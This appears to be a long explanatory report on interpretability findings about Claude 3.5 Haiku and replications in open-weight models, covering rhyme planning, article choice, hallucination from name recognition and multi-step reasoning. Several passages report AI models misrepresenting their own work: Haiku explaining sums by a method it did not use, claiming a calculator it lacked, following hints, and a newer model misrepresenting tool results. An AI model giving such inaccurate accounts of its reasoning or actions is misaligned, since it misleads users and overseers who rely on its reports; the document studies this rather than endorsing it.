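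If a model doesn't mention a hint, that doesn't prove its written reasoning was fake, either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that giving models more room to write raised the rate at which they mentioned hints to as much as 90% in some settings, and that a hint can influence the answer through the written steps even when the model never mentions it. The evidence about Haiku is stronger than a missing mention, because the graph and the follow-up test both show where the 0.8 came from.

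Newer Claude models share some of this weakness. They still switch to hinted answers, though less often when the hint is wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model released in February 2026, includes a case study on misrepresenting the results of tools, which is similar to Haiku claiming to use a calculator it didn't have.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

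Training a model only to predict text encourages it to guess. When the researchers gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without conversation formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, as a user would, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

The graph for the apology contains a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer". Features active in almost any exchange between a user and the assistant activate this group directly, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names also promote declining, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

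Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The researchers then asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. For Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. For Batson, it said it couldn't confidently name one.

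| Question | "Known answer" features | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Active | Inactive or weak | Correct |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Several active, but weaker than for Jordan | Suppressed | Names someone else's paper |

Haiku seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and taken that as a sign that it knew the answer. Once it was going to answer, a famous paper from his field was a reasonable guess. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined this question too.

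Anyone who looks up the paper can see the error, and a benchmark of factual questions can measure how often such errors happen. The graph also suggests a cause. The model seems to check whether the person is familiar when it should check whether it can recall the fact. If so, Haiku should invent answers most often when the person is famous and the fact is obscure, such as the title of a great novelist's first short story. It should also sometimes decline a question it could have answered, because the name is unfamiliar.

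A rival could test both predictions without seeing inside the model. Suppose, for illustration, that Haiku invents an answer to 5% of ordinary factual questions but to 30% of those pairing a famous name with an obscure fact. Then 200 ordinary questions would produce about 10 errors, and 200 targeted ones about 60. By running the same questions on several products, including its own, the rival could see which ones most often confuse recognising a name with knowing the answer.

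The mechanism itself would not have surprised a well-read rival. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), published four months before the Haiku study, had already identified features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. It reports that increasing the unknown-entity feature made the chat version decline almost every question, while increasing a known-entity feature could make it hallucinate. A rival therefore learns little from Haiku's similar mechanism about whether Anthropic trains its models in an unusual way, but can still use it to write better tests.

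It is less certain how much of Haiku's behaviour the mechanism explains. Lindsey and colleagues had to use intervention strengths that were high compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make Haiku decline. They conclude that they had found only part of the explanation.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, show why the strength matters. They steered the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B as hard as the original researchers had, and the share of 400 questions about unfamiliar entities that the model declined to answer rose from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature, at the name only, to a value near the top of the range it reaches on ordinary questions. The share rose by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Pushing the feature beyond that range at the same position raised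 the share by 12 points. They also copied the feature's natural value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones, which reproduced only about 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declined. Strong steering can therefore produce a large effect through a feature that has little effect in ordinary operation.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma models. A signal inside them distinguished obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but intervening on that signal did not control hallucination.

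Che and Li tested single features in a small model, and the groups of features that Anthropic found in Haiku may have a larger effect. But a rival has more reason to believe that these groups track familiarity than that they cause most of Haiku's invented facts. The prediction about famous names is easy to check, so it is worth testing even if the circuit accounts for only some of the errors.

Newer models still invent facts. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates much less than Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model makes slightly more false factual claims than Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. The *System Card* also reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

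The newer model can be more accurate and still make more false claims if it declines less often. Suppose the older model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 50 right, while the newer one answers 75 and gets 63 right. The newer model then makes 12 false claims instead of 10. A "can't answer" default that is easier to switch off would produce this pattern, but so would other changes.

### Explaining a sum

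The third weakness, a mismatch between Haiku's explanation and its apparent method, can't be seen in its answer. Right after answering 36 + 59 in one word, Haiku explained that it had carried the 1, as taught in school. The researchers also drew a graph for this longer exchange and found the same features as for the plain sum, so the model had apparently not switched to that method.

The answer is correct, and carrying the 1 is a correct way to reach it, so a user who read the exchange would have no reason to doubt the explanation. Anyone who checks the false cosine or the false paper can see the error, but here the problem is visible only in the graph.

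If Haiku learned to add and to explain adding separately, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest, similar mismatches should appear wherever the model does something in its own way but people have a standard explanation for it. A rival developer that trained its own model on Haiku's explanations would then mostly be teaching it textbook accounts. The developer could check its model for the same fault by asking it to explain a sum and comparing the explanation with a graph of how the model computed that sum.

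A model may still carry in some cases. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied Olmo-3 7B, an open-weight model, on sums of up to six digits. Dalton could read the carries from the model's internal state with probes, but changing that state almost never altered the answer in the way a changed carry should. On 64 pairs of problems, one method of changing the state produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the finished model, and another never did.

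The carries that the model wrote down mattered more. Dalton found that blocking the finished model's attention to written steps about carrying changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to random passages did. A model's account of carrying may therefore be fairly accurate when it writes its working first and uses it, but wrong when it answers in one word and explains afterwards, as Haiku did. A customer who wants an explanation that reflects the computation can ask for the working before the answer, although the cosine problem shows that a model can invent working too.

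Anthropic reports that Opus 5 often says it cannot introspect reliably. This is closer to the truth than Haiku's claim to have carried the 1, but Opus 5 could have learned to say it from text about language models. To find out whether Opus 5 describes its own arithmetic more accurately than Haiku does, someone would have to trace how it adds two numbers and compare that with its explanation.

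## Planning compared across open-weight models

The circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model plans rhymes, but it examined only one model, so it could not show whether planning is rare or common. Other teams have since looked for planning in open-weight models, mainly Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Their results determine how much the claim that Haiku plans ahead should change a rival's opinion of it.

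Published findings on planning in open-weight models conflict less than they seem to, because each team tested a different claim. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes planning as universal in models with at least one billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen) concludes that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in a model with 14 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models and found only one that plans at the line break, as Haiku does.

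### Rhyming ahead

Maar and colleagues wanted a test that would run on many models without a transcoder. They took ten rhyme families, a family being a set of words that all rhyme with one another, such as "king" and "ring", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write most of the 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they compared its internal state near the end of the first line in the two cases. To move a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", for instance, they would add

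steering vector = 1.5 × (average state on "pain" lines − average state on "sick" lines)

They estimated the averages from 85 lines per family and kept the other 20 for testing. They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The model then wrote the second line freely, 50 times for each test line.

The test covered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and steering at the last word worked at least partly in all of them. In most, the steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended in the correct one. Steering fell well short of that only in Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B before fine-tuning, which were the worst at rhyming without steering. The 23 are not independent cases, because they are versions of 12 models from three companies, with 11 tested both before and after fine-tuning.

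Hanna and Ameisen got a similar result with transcoder features. They gave the first lines of 985 couplets to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and boosted those for a sound from another couplet. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. If near-rhymes that share only a vowel count, such as "craze" and "page", the largest model's rate without intervention rises to about 80%, and the larger models' rate with it rises to as much as 60%.

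Steering at the last word of the first line is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because even a model that doesn't plan has to get the rhyme sound from that word. Suppose the first line ends in "brick". A model could write "And stood for years, enduring every" without having chosen the final word, then attend back to "brick" and pick "trick". If researchers had changed the state at "brick" to resemble that of a word like "pain", the same model would have ended on something like "rain", still without planning.

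Hanna and Ameisen traced a rhyming circuit in the larger Qwen-3 models. These models start the second line of a couplet with little sign of a plan. As the line nears its end, features that mark the approaching end become active and direct the model's attention to the end of the first line, where the features for the rhyme sound are. When the researchers suppressed these line-ending features, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. When they boosted the same features at the start of the line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens early.

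Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning because the features at the end of the first line cause the later rhyme. That fits their definition, but any model that can rhyme must have something similar, so a competitor can already tell from a few of Haiku's couplets that Haiku has it.

### Writing towards the rhyme

Backward planning is a stronger claim, because an improvising model would not fit the middle of the second line to the rhyme.

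Maar and colleagues tested whether a line's wording favours its rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, leaving a fragment such as "And stood for years, enduring every". They then had the same model supply a last word. Nothing in the fragment indicates the rhyme, so if the model still tends to produce words like "trick", that tendency must come from the wording. In all the models, the original rhyme came back more often than chance.

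Steering experiments give fairly good evidence that the models plan rhymes, and that the topic of a couplet alone doesn't explain them. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", which may end in "sing" simply because birds sing. When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The topic is the same, but the words before the rhyme now suit a different ending. When the researchers deleted the first line and the last word from steered couplets, the models completed the second line with the new rhyme about as often as they had completed ordinary couplets with the original rhyme.

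In a harder test, Hanna and Ameisen took the second line a model wrote normally and the one it wrote while steered towards a new rhyme, and removed the last word from each. They then had the model finish both lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had chosen its earlier words to lead up to that rhyme, it should have succeeded more often with the line it wrote under steering. The Qwen-3 models did about equally well with both. Steering did change the middle of the line, and in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters it did so more than ordinary random sampling, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

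Both results can be right. In Maar's test, the fragment is the only clue to the rhyme, so even a slight bias in the wording shows up. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering supplies the rhyme whichever line the model is finishing, so a slight bias would add little. The strongest model Maar and colleagues tested, Gemma3 27B, also has about twice as many parameters as the largest Qwen-3 model whose circuits Hanna and Ameisen traced. In both studies, the larger models came closer to planning backwards. The evidence so far suggests that small models have a weak tendency to plan backwards in couplets, but it doesn't show how strong that tendency becomes in large models.

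In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, the same first line about a carrot that Lindsey's team had given Haiku. Gemma replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The couplet rhymes, but Nainani's team found no planning behind it.

They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted the future word itself, and if suppressing the feature early changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the future word from the output. No feature in Gemma met all of these conditions. Some features in the graph stood for sounds and others for compulsion ("had to grab", "must"), and the features that pushed towards "habit" affected the output only at the final token. A model that keeps the sound "-it" available from the first line onwards, but not a particular word,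 could pass Maar's steering test and fail this one.

Haiku, by contrast, already represented the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Maar and colleagues looked for this kind of planning in two Gemma models by steering them to end a couplet in either "night" or "light". Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B, a weaker effect than steering towards a whole rhyme family had. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge as models grow, and may work better in larger models like Haiku.

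Differences in tools may explain part of the gap. Lindsey and colleagues could pick out features for single words, while the steering vectors for "night" and "light" came from a handful of prompts. Still, other teams have found planning for a particular word in open models less often than anything else the Haiku study reported about rhyme.

### Planning one word ahead

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen tested models on this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of their 458 descriptions, 353 call for "a". A model that always wrote "a" would therefore be right 77% of the time, so the researchers scored the two articles separately.

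All five Qwen-3 models got "a" right more than 80% of the time. The two smallest never wrote "an", the middle two did somewhat better, and only the model with 14 billion parameters got "an" right more than 80% of the time. In a similar task, the model has to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is", because only one dog remains. The model with 8 billion parameters was already perfect on this task, while the one with 4 billion scored just below chance. The smaller models could do the subtraction, since when they wrote "are" they went on to write "1 dog", but they did not use the answer to choose the verb.

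In the model with 14 billion parameters, the features for "accountant" are active before the article, and they activate features that promote "an". When the researchers switched off such features, the models that normally succeeded got "an" wrong more often. When they multiplied the features' activity by five on examples where models had failed, the models got many more of those examples right. This worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models seem to have the beginnings of the mechanism, but it is usually too weak to determine the article. Far fewer of these features were active on the examples they got wrong.

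Maar and colleagues reported that planning for "a" and "an" works in all 23 of their models, including the smallest. They took pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart" and, at the end of a question, steered each model from one answer towards the other. The share of "a" and "an" in the answers shifted in the right direction every time, before the noun appeared. This result is compatible with the failures of the small Qwen-3 models, because Maar's team measured whether steering the answer changes the article, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the model gets the article right without steering. A model with a weak planning mechanism can pass the steering test and still write "a" before "accountant" most of the time.

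Maar and colleagues also checked whether the planned answer determines the verb or the verb determines the answer. They asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Steering the model towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they wrote "is" for the model without steering it, it never answered "1", so the steering did not work just by changing the verb. Steering changed the answer much less often on most of the other questions.

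A rival learns almost nothing from the article test that ordinary use wouldn't show, since anyone can see whether a model writes "an accountant". The circuit shows how the model picks the right article, and the comparison across sizes shows that a modest-sized open model already does so reliably.

### Information at the line break

It is unsurprising that the rhyme is represented at the last word of the first line, because that word has a sound. A line break has none, so if a model uses the rhyme from there, the model must have moved the rhyme there before the second line began, which looks more like preparation. Ma and Rui therefore asked separately whether the rhyme can be read from the line break and whether the model uses it there.

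For the first question, the researchers had a model complete 1,000 couplets and trained a classifier, called a probe, to predict the rhyme word from the model's state at the line break. They trained a second probe on the state one token later, after the model had begun the second line. If the line break plays a special role, the first probe should be more accurate. Its advantage grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points with 1 billion parameters to 38 with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

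To find out whether models use this information, Ma and Rui ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They copied the internal state at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, they copied the state at the last word, and the second line ended in "someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they copied the states at all layers at once.

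| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
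| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme at the line break. When the researchers swapped one layer at a time, swapping the best layer redirected 63% of its second lines, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. This figure comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 second lines each, and rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Five pairs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but no other model came close at the line break, so the contrast is probably real. Ma and Rui also repeated the experiment with steering vectors on the largest model in each family, using far more data. Steering at the line break redirected 85% to 95% of lines in the middle layers of Gemma-3-27B and had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

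In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Swapping the last word's state changes the rhyme in the early layers but stops doing so around layer 30 of 62, when swapping the line break's state begins to change it. Ma and Rui traced this move to five attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. Replacing only what these heads sent from the last word to the line break redirected 57% of lines, nearly as many as replacing the line break's whole state. Replacing what randomly chosen sets of heads sent redirected none.

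Probes can also detect the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but changing it there has almost no effect. Ma and Rui suggest that the information may simply accumulate. If the line-break token attends strongly to the word before it, its state will contain that word's sound whether or not anything later uses it. A study that relied on probes alone would conclude that all three of these large models plan at the line break, but the swaps support this for only one.

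### Size or family

The table is evidence against a link between planning at the line break and general strength. Gemma-3-27B plans at the line break, but Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters, does not. If there were a link, a rival could take this kind of planning as a sign that a model is large or good.

Maar and colleagues provide a sharper counterexample. Of the 23 models they tested, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and the older, much smaller Gemma2 9B. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after the first line of a couplet. It is not active on the line break after the second line, where there is no rhyme left to plan. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size, is active on the rhyming words but not on the line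 break, which fits the finding that steering Llama there does not work. A rival that used line-break planning to measure a model's strength would have to rank Gemma2 9B above Llama-3.1-70B, which has almost eight times as many parameters.

The planning site seems to be only partly related to model family. Both open models that use the line break are Gemmas, but Ma and Rui found no effect there in Gemma-3 models with 1, 4 or 12 billion parameters. The 12-billion-parameter model is larger than the Gemma2 model that does use the line break. Haiku, which comes from a different company, also uses it.

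Differences in how models divide text into tokens may explain part of this result. The first lines that Ma and Rui used end in a comma. Qwen and Llama encode the comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma encodes them as two. This could affect where a model keeps the rhyme, but it cannot fully explain the difference. The smaller Gemma-3 models also have a separate token for the line break but make no use of it. The first lines that Maar and colleagues print have no comma at the end, and steering at the line break still had little effect on Llama and Qwen. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is Gemma-3-27B's design or its training.

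It is also unclear whether using the line break makes a model better at rhyming. Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model could no longer rhyme well with both blocked, but it still planned well with only one blocked. Its lines led up to the rhyme best when it had access to both. The line break therefore seems to be a second route for the same information, with a modest benefit. Maar and colleagues say they do not know whether the more elaborate circuit explains why these models plan better than others.

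### Planning outside couplets

A model might plan its rhymes and still do little planning elsewhere. Ma and Rui first ran their probes on ordinary text, where nothing forces a particular word to appear later. The probes could partly predict the next few tokens, but eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from how common each token is. In couplets, the rhyme word comes on average eight tokens after the line break, and the probe at the line break predicted it far better than probes did at that distance in ordinary text. So the rhyme can be predicted early because the form of a couplet requires it.

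Probes also detect planning only a short way ahead in written reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes probes that predict upcoming tokens from a model's state as it writes out a chain of thought. The correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time only for the next two steps. The probes could predict further ahead only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. A failed probe doesn't prove that a plan is absent, since the plan may take a form the probe cannot read. But these results give a rival no reason to infer from planned rhymes that a model also plans long arguments.

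Planning also varies from task to task within one model. In Spanish, a model has to choose "el" or "la" before it writes the noun. The largest Qwen-3 model Hanna and Ameisen studied had learned to use "an" in English but never got "la" right more than 60% of the time. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme forward contribute little when the model answers questions, so Maar and colleagues think planning a rhyme and planning an answer use separate circuits. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal, learning it first where it improves their predictions most. If so, a model's planning on one task is weak evidence about its planning on another.

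Nainani and colleagues found the same unevenness in code. They studied the first 60 short Python exercises that the fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B solved. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python refers to as position 1. Features that promote "1" were already active at the word "sorted", well before the model wrote the number. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket early and failed the exercise. On other exercises, and sometimes at the very next token, the model improvised. It has only about two billion parameters, and it planned in some code exercises even though it improvised the carrot couplet.

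Planning scores generally rise with the number of parameters in all three comparisons, but it is risky to read much into this trend. The tasks are simple, and the largest model tested has 70 billion parameters. Nobody has published comparable results for the largest open models, and a model trained mainly on code could plan differently from one trained mainly on prose.

### What each claim is worth to a rival

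A laboratory can check these findings itself with little computing time. Hanna and Ameisen, one of whom works at Anthropic, released their code and say that their experiments take about one day on a single Nvidia H200 graphics processor. The experiments can also run, more slowly, on a processor with as little as 40 gigabytes of memory, and they need about three terabytes of disk space. Drawing a graph takes seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest.

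This takes few resources partly because transcoders for Qwen-3 already existed. Maar and colleagues point out that training a cross-layer transcoder, the kind used on Haiku, takes days on a high-end processor even for a modest model. Swapping states needs no transcoder, and Ma and Rui's main results come from five pairs of prompts per model. A competitor could run the same swaps on its own models with very little preparation to learn whether Haiku's behaviour is unusual compared with them.

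Such a competitor learns almost nothing about a model's strength from the claim that the model plans rhymes ahead. Every model that Maar and colleagues tested, including those with a billion parameters, keeps the rhyme available from the end of the first line, so the likelihood ratio between a strong model and a weak one is close to 1.

How much a claim of backward planning reveals about a model depends on what the model plans. Qwen-3 reliably chooses "an" before "accountant" at 14 billion parameters, so finding this ability reveals little about a capable commercial model, and a rival can see it in the output anyway. Shaping a whole line to reach one particular word, as Haiku did with "rabbit", seems to be rarer. Hanna and Ameisen found only a little of it in the largest Qwen-3 model they studied, where some features promoted a specific word a few tokens early and helped produce phrases such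 as "in the night". When they used such features to steer the model in plain stories, it reached the word through a coherent sentence only 10% of the time.

The finding gives a reason to expect more planning in large models than in small ones. It doesn't show that Haiku plans more than other models of similar strength, because nobody has run the same test on them. It would also give a rival reason to stop assuming that Haiku is comparable to a small open model, but anyone who had used Haiku or seen its benchmark scores would already have dropped that assumption.

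Planning at the line break sets a model apart from most open models, since only two of those tested do it. But those two have 9 and 27 billion parameters, much larger models do not do it, and nobody knows what in the two models' design or training produces it. A rival developer could check its own models for this planning, but if they lacked it, the developer would not know what to change or whether the change would improve their verse.

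## Multi-step reasoning and shared language concepts in other models

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines facts without writing out the steps, and that it uses many of the same features in several languages. Researchers have since found both in open-weight models, including some far smaller than commercial models. Outsiders can also measure how often a commercial model succeeds at multi-step reasoning by sending it questions and marking the answers.

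### The Dallas circuit in smaller models

The best-known replication uses Anthropic's public tracing library. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) ran the Dallas question on Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features and found features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", as in Haiku. They then took the California features from a similar question about Oakland and boosted them on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The model's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

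Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B without a transcoder. They traced individual neurons, measuring them at an earlier point inside each MLP layer than most previous work. The resulting circuits were about as small as those made of features. For the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose existing, automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful. These 23 fell into the six groups known from Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states.

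| Model | Parts traced | Answer without intervention | After intervention on the middle step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder features | Austin, 98% | Sacramento, 97% (California features swapped in) |
| Gemma-2 2B | Transcoder features | Austin, 44% | Sacramento, 30% (California features boosted, Texas suppressed) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Individual neurons | Austin | Capitals of other states (Texas neurons suppressed) |

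Other researchers now use the Dallas question as a standard example. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces it in Gemma-2 2B with a method that focuses on what causes the model's attention patterns, which the original Haiku graphs took as given. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses the Dallas question, the carrot couplet and "the opposite of small" to test a way of grouping features automatically.

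*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the multi-step circuits in Gemma-2 2B look similar to those in Claude, "a vastly larger and more competent model". This judgement comes from comparing diagrams, and nobody has measured the similarity. When Arora's team picked 23 of the 257 neurons, they also knew which groups Lindsey's team had found, so their selection partly explains the match. The interventions are better evidence, because changing the middle step changed the answer in the expected direction in all three models.

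Given the replications, a rival can learn little about Haiku's strength from the Dallas circuit. If a two-billion-parameter model has the circuit, a weak model is about as likely to have it as a strong one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Haiku might still differ from small models in how reliably it uses the circuit and in how many cases the circuit handles. Haiku gave "Austin" 98% of the time and Gemma 44%, but a rival can estimate those rates by asking each model the question repeatedly. Haiku's circuit also worked when researchers swapped in features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire, whereas Hanna and Piotrowski's paper describes only the California swap. If Gemma failed on the others, the range of cases a circuit handles would be a better sign of a model's strength than the presence of the circuit. A rival could test that range without seeing inside the model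 by asking many unusual two-step questions, provided the rival could tell reasoned answers from memorized ones.

### Measuring how often a model combines facts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-step questions for testing whether models can reason without shortcuts. Their running example of a shortcut involves the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which is also where she was born, so a model could get it right without knowing her birth year or where the 1984 Games took place.

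An outsider can follow their procedure with any model that answers questions:

1. Ask for each of the two facts separately, and keep only the questions for which the model knows both.
2. Remove questions whose starting point and answer appear together in the same document, since the model could have memorised the pair. Companies rarely publish their training data, so Yang's team searched 4.8 billion documents from public collections instead.
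3. Ask the question again without the starting point, for instance by replacing "Scarlett Johansson" with "the person". If the model still gets it right, it may be guessing a common answer, so remove the question.
4. Ask the full question as a fill-in-the-blank, with an instruction to give only the answer. Remove replies that list several candidates or write out the middle step.

The score is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly.

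When Yang's team built a version of their test without these controls, the average score was about three times as high. They also checked an older set of questions about celebrities and found that in 85% of them, the celebrity and the answer appeared together somewhere in a single public collection of training text. For questions asking for the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%. The Dallas question has the same problem, because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin.

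Yang's team tested 41 models, including the leading commercial models of 2024. The table shows the two best.

| Questions | Number in the test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle step is a country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Middle step is a year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |

*The scores cover only the questions that remained for each model after the controls.*

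The overall score depends mostly on the mix of questions, since the intermediate answer is a year in 96% of them. If it had been a year in half the questions and a country in the other half, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 45%. The country result is also narrow, because 123 of the 166 country questions ask for a national anthem. It is good evidence that these models can get from a university or a person to a country and then to its anthem, but weaker evidence for other questions that go through a country.

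When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it scored 92.8% overall, so it knew the facts about years and could combine them, but it usually had to write down the year to do so. A competitor could exploit this weakness, or a customer could avoid it. For example, a product that fills in spreadsheet cells with one-word answers should do badly on questions that go through a date, and letting the model write out its working first should fix most of the errors.

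This study appeared four months before the Haiku study, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a larger model in the same family as Haiku. A rival who had read the earlier study already knew that models of this generation can often combine two facts internally when the middle step is a country. A US state is a similar middle step, so the Texas features in Haiku should not have surprised that rival much.

### Why a rate is worth more than an example

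One success in a circuit study is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. Even if researchers had picked the prompt at random, one success in one attempt would be compatible with any true rate from about 2.5% to 100%. Because researchers choose which prompts to publish, the true rate could be even lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, answered 434 of roughly 5,200 questions correctly, which puts its true rate on this test within about one percentage point of 8.4%.

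The outside test is also easy to repeat. It takes five short queries per question (one for each fact, one for the full question and two for the guessing check), or about 36,000 for the whole set. A rival can run it on the day a model comes out, whereas Anthropic published its circuit study five months after releasing Haiku.

A model that can recall more facts is tested on a larger and probably harder set of two-step questions, so Yang's team compared related models only on questions that counted for all of them. On those questions, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash. The larger models improved much more when they could write out their reasoning.

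Yang and colleagues tested only two-step questions because they feared that models might not answer any three-step questions correctly. A three-step question requires a model to combine facts twice. If each combination succeeded 6.7% of the time, independently of the other, the model would answer about 0.45% of the questions correctly, or three in 650. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines questions with up to four steps, including why a model that knows every fact in a chain can still fail to combine them.

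All of these scores are out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which began rolling out in September 2026, appears able to answer some four- and five-step questions in a single word. Anyone repeating the test on newer models also has to make sure the models don't write out reasoning before they answer. Otherwise, a model that reasons about the year in hidden text and then replies with one word would get credit for combining the facts internally. Many newer models reason this way by default, and some interfaces hide the reasoning but report how many tokens it used.

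### Inventing facts to rule out memory

Searching public documents can't prove that a company's private training data never contained a pair. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on statements about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing. Each statement appeared in 30 wordings, and the training data also included worked examples of two-step questions about other characters. They then asked the models questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

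All four models had learned the individual facts and did well when they could reason in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The Dallas interventions show that language models can combine facts internally, although this result alone suggests they can't. The researchers then tested questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite programming language. The model had learned the invented facts almost perfectly and knew about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly without writing out any intermediate steps, so it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it probably knew both. It can't have memorised these answers, because no training document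 could have linked an invented person to Scala's creator.

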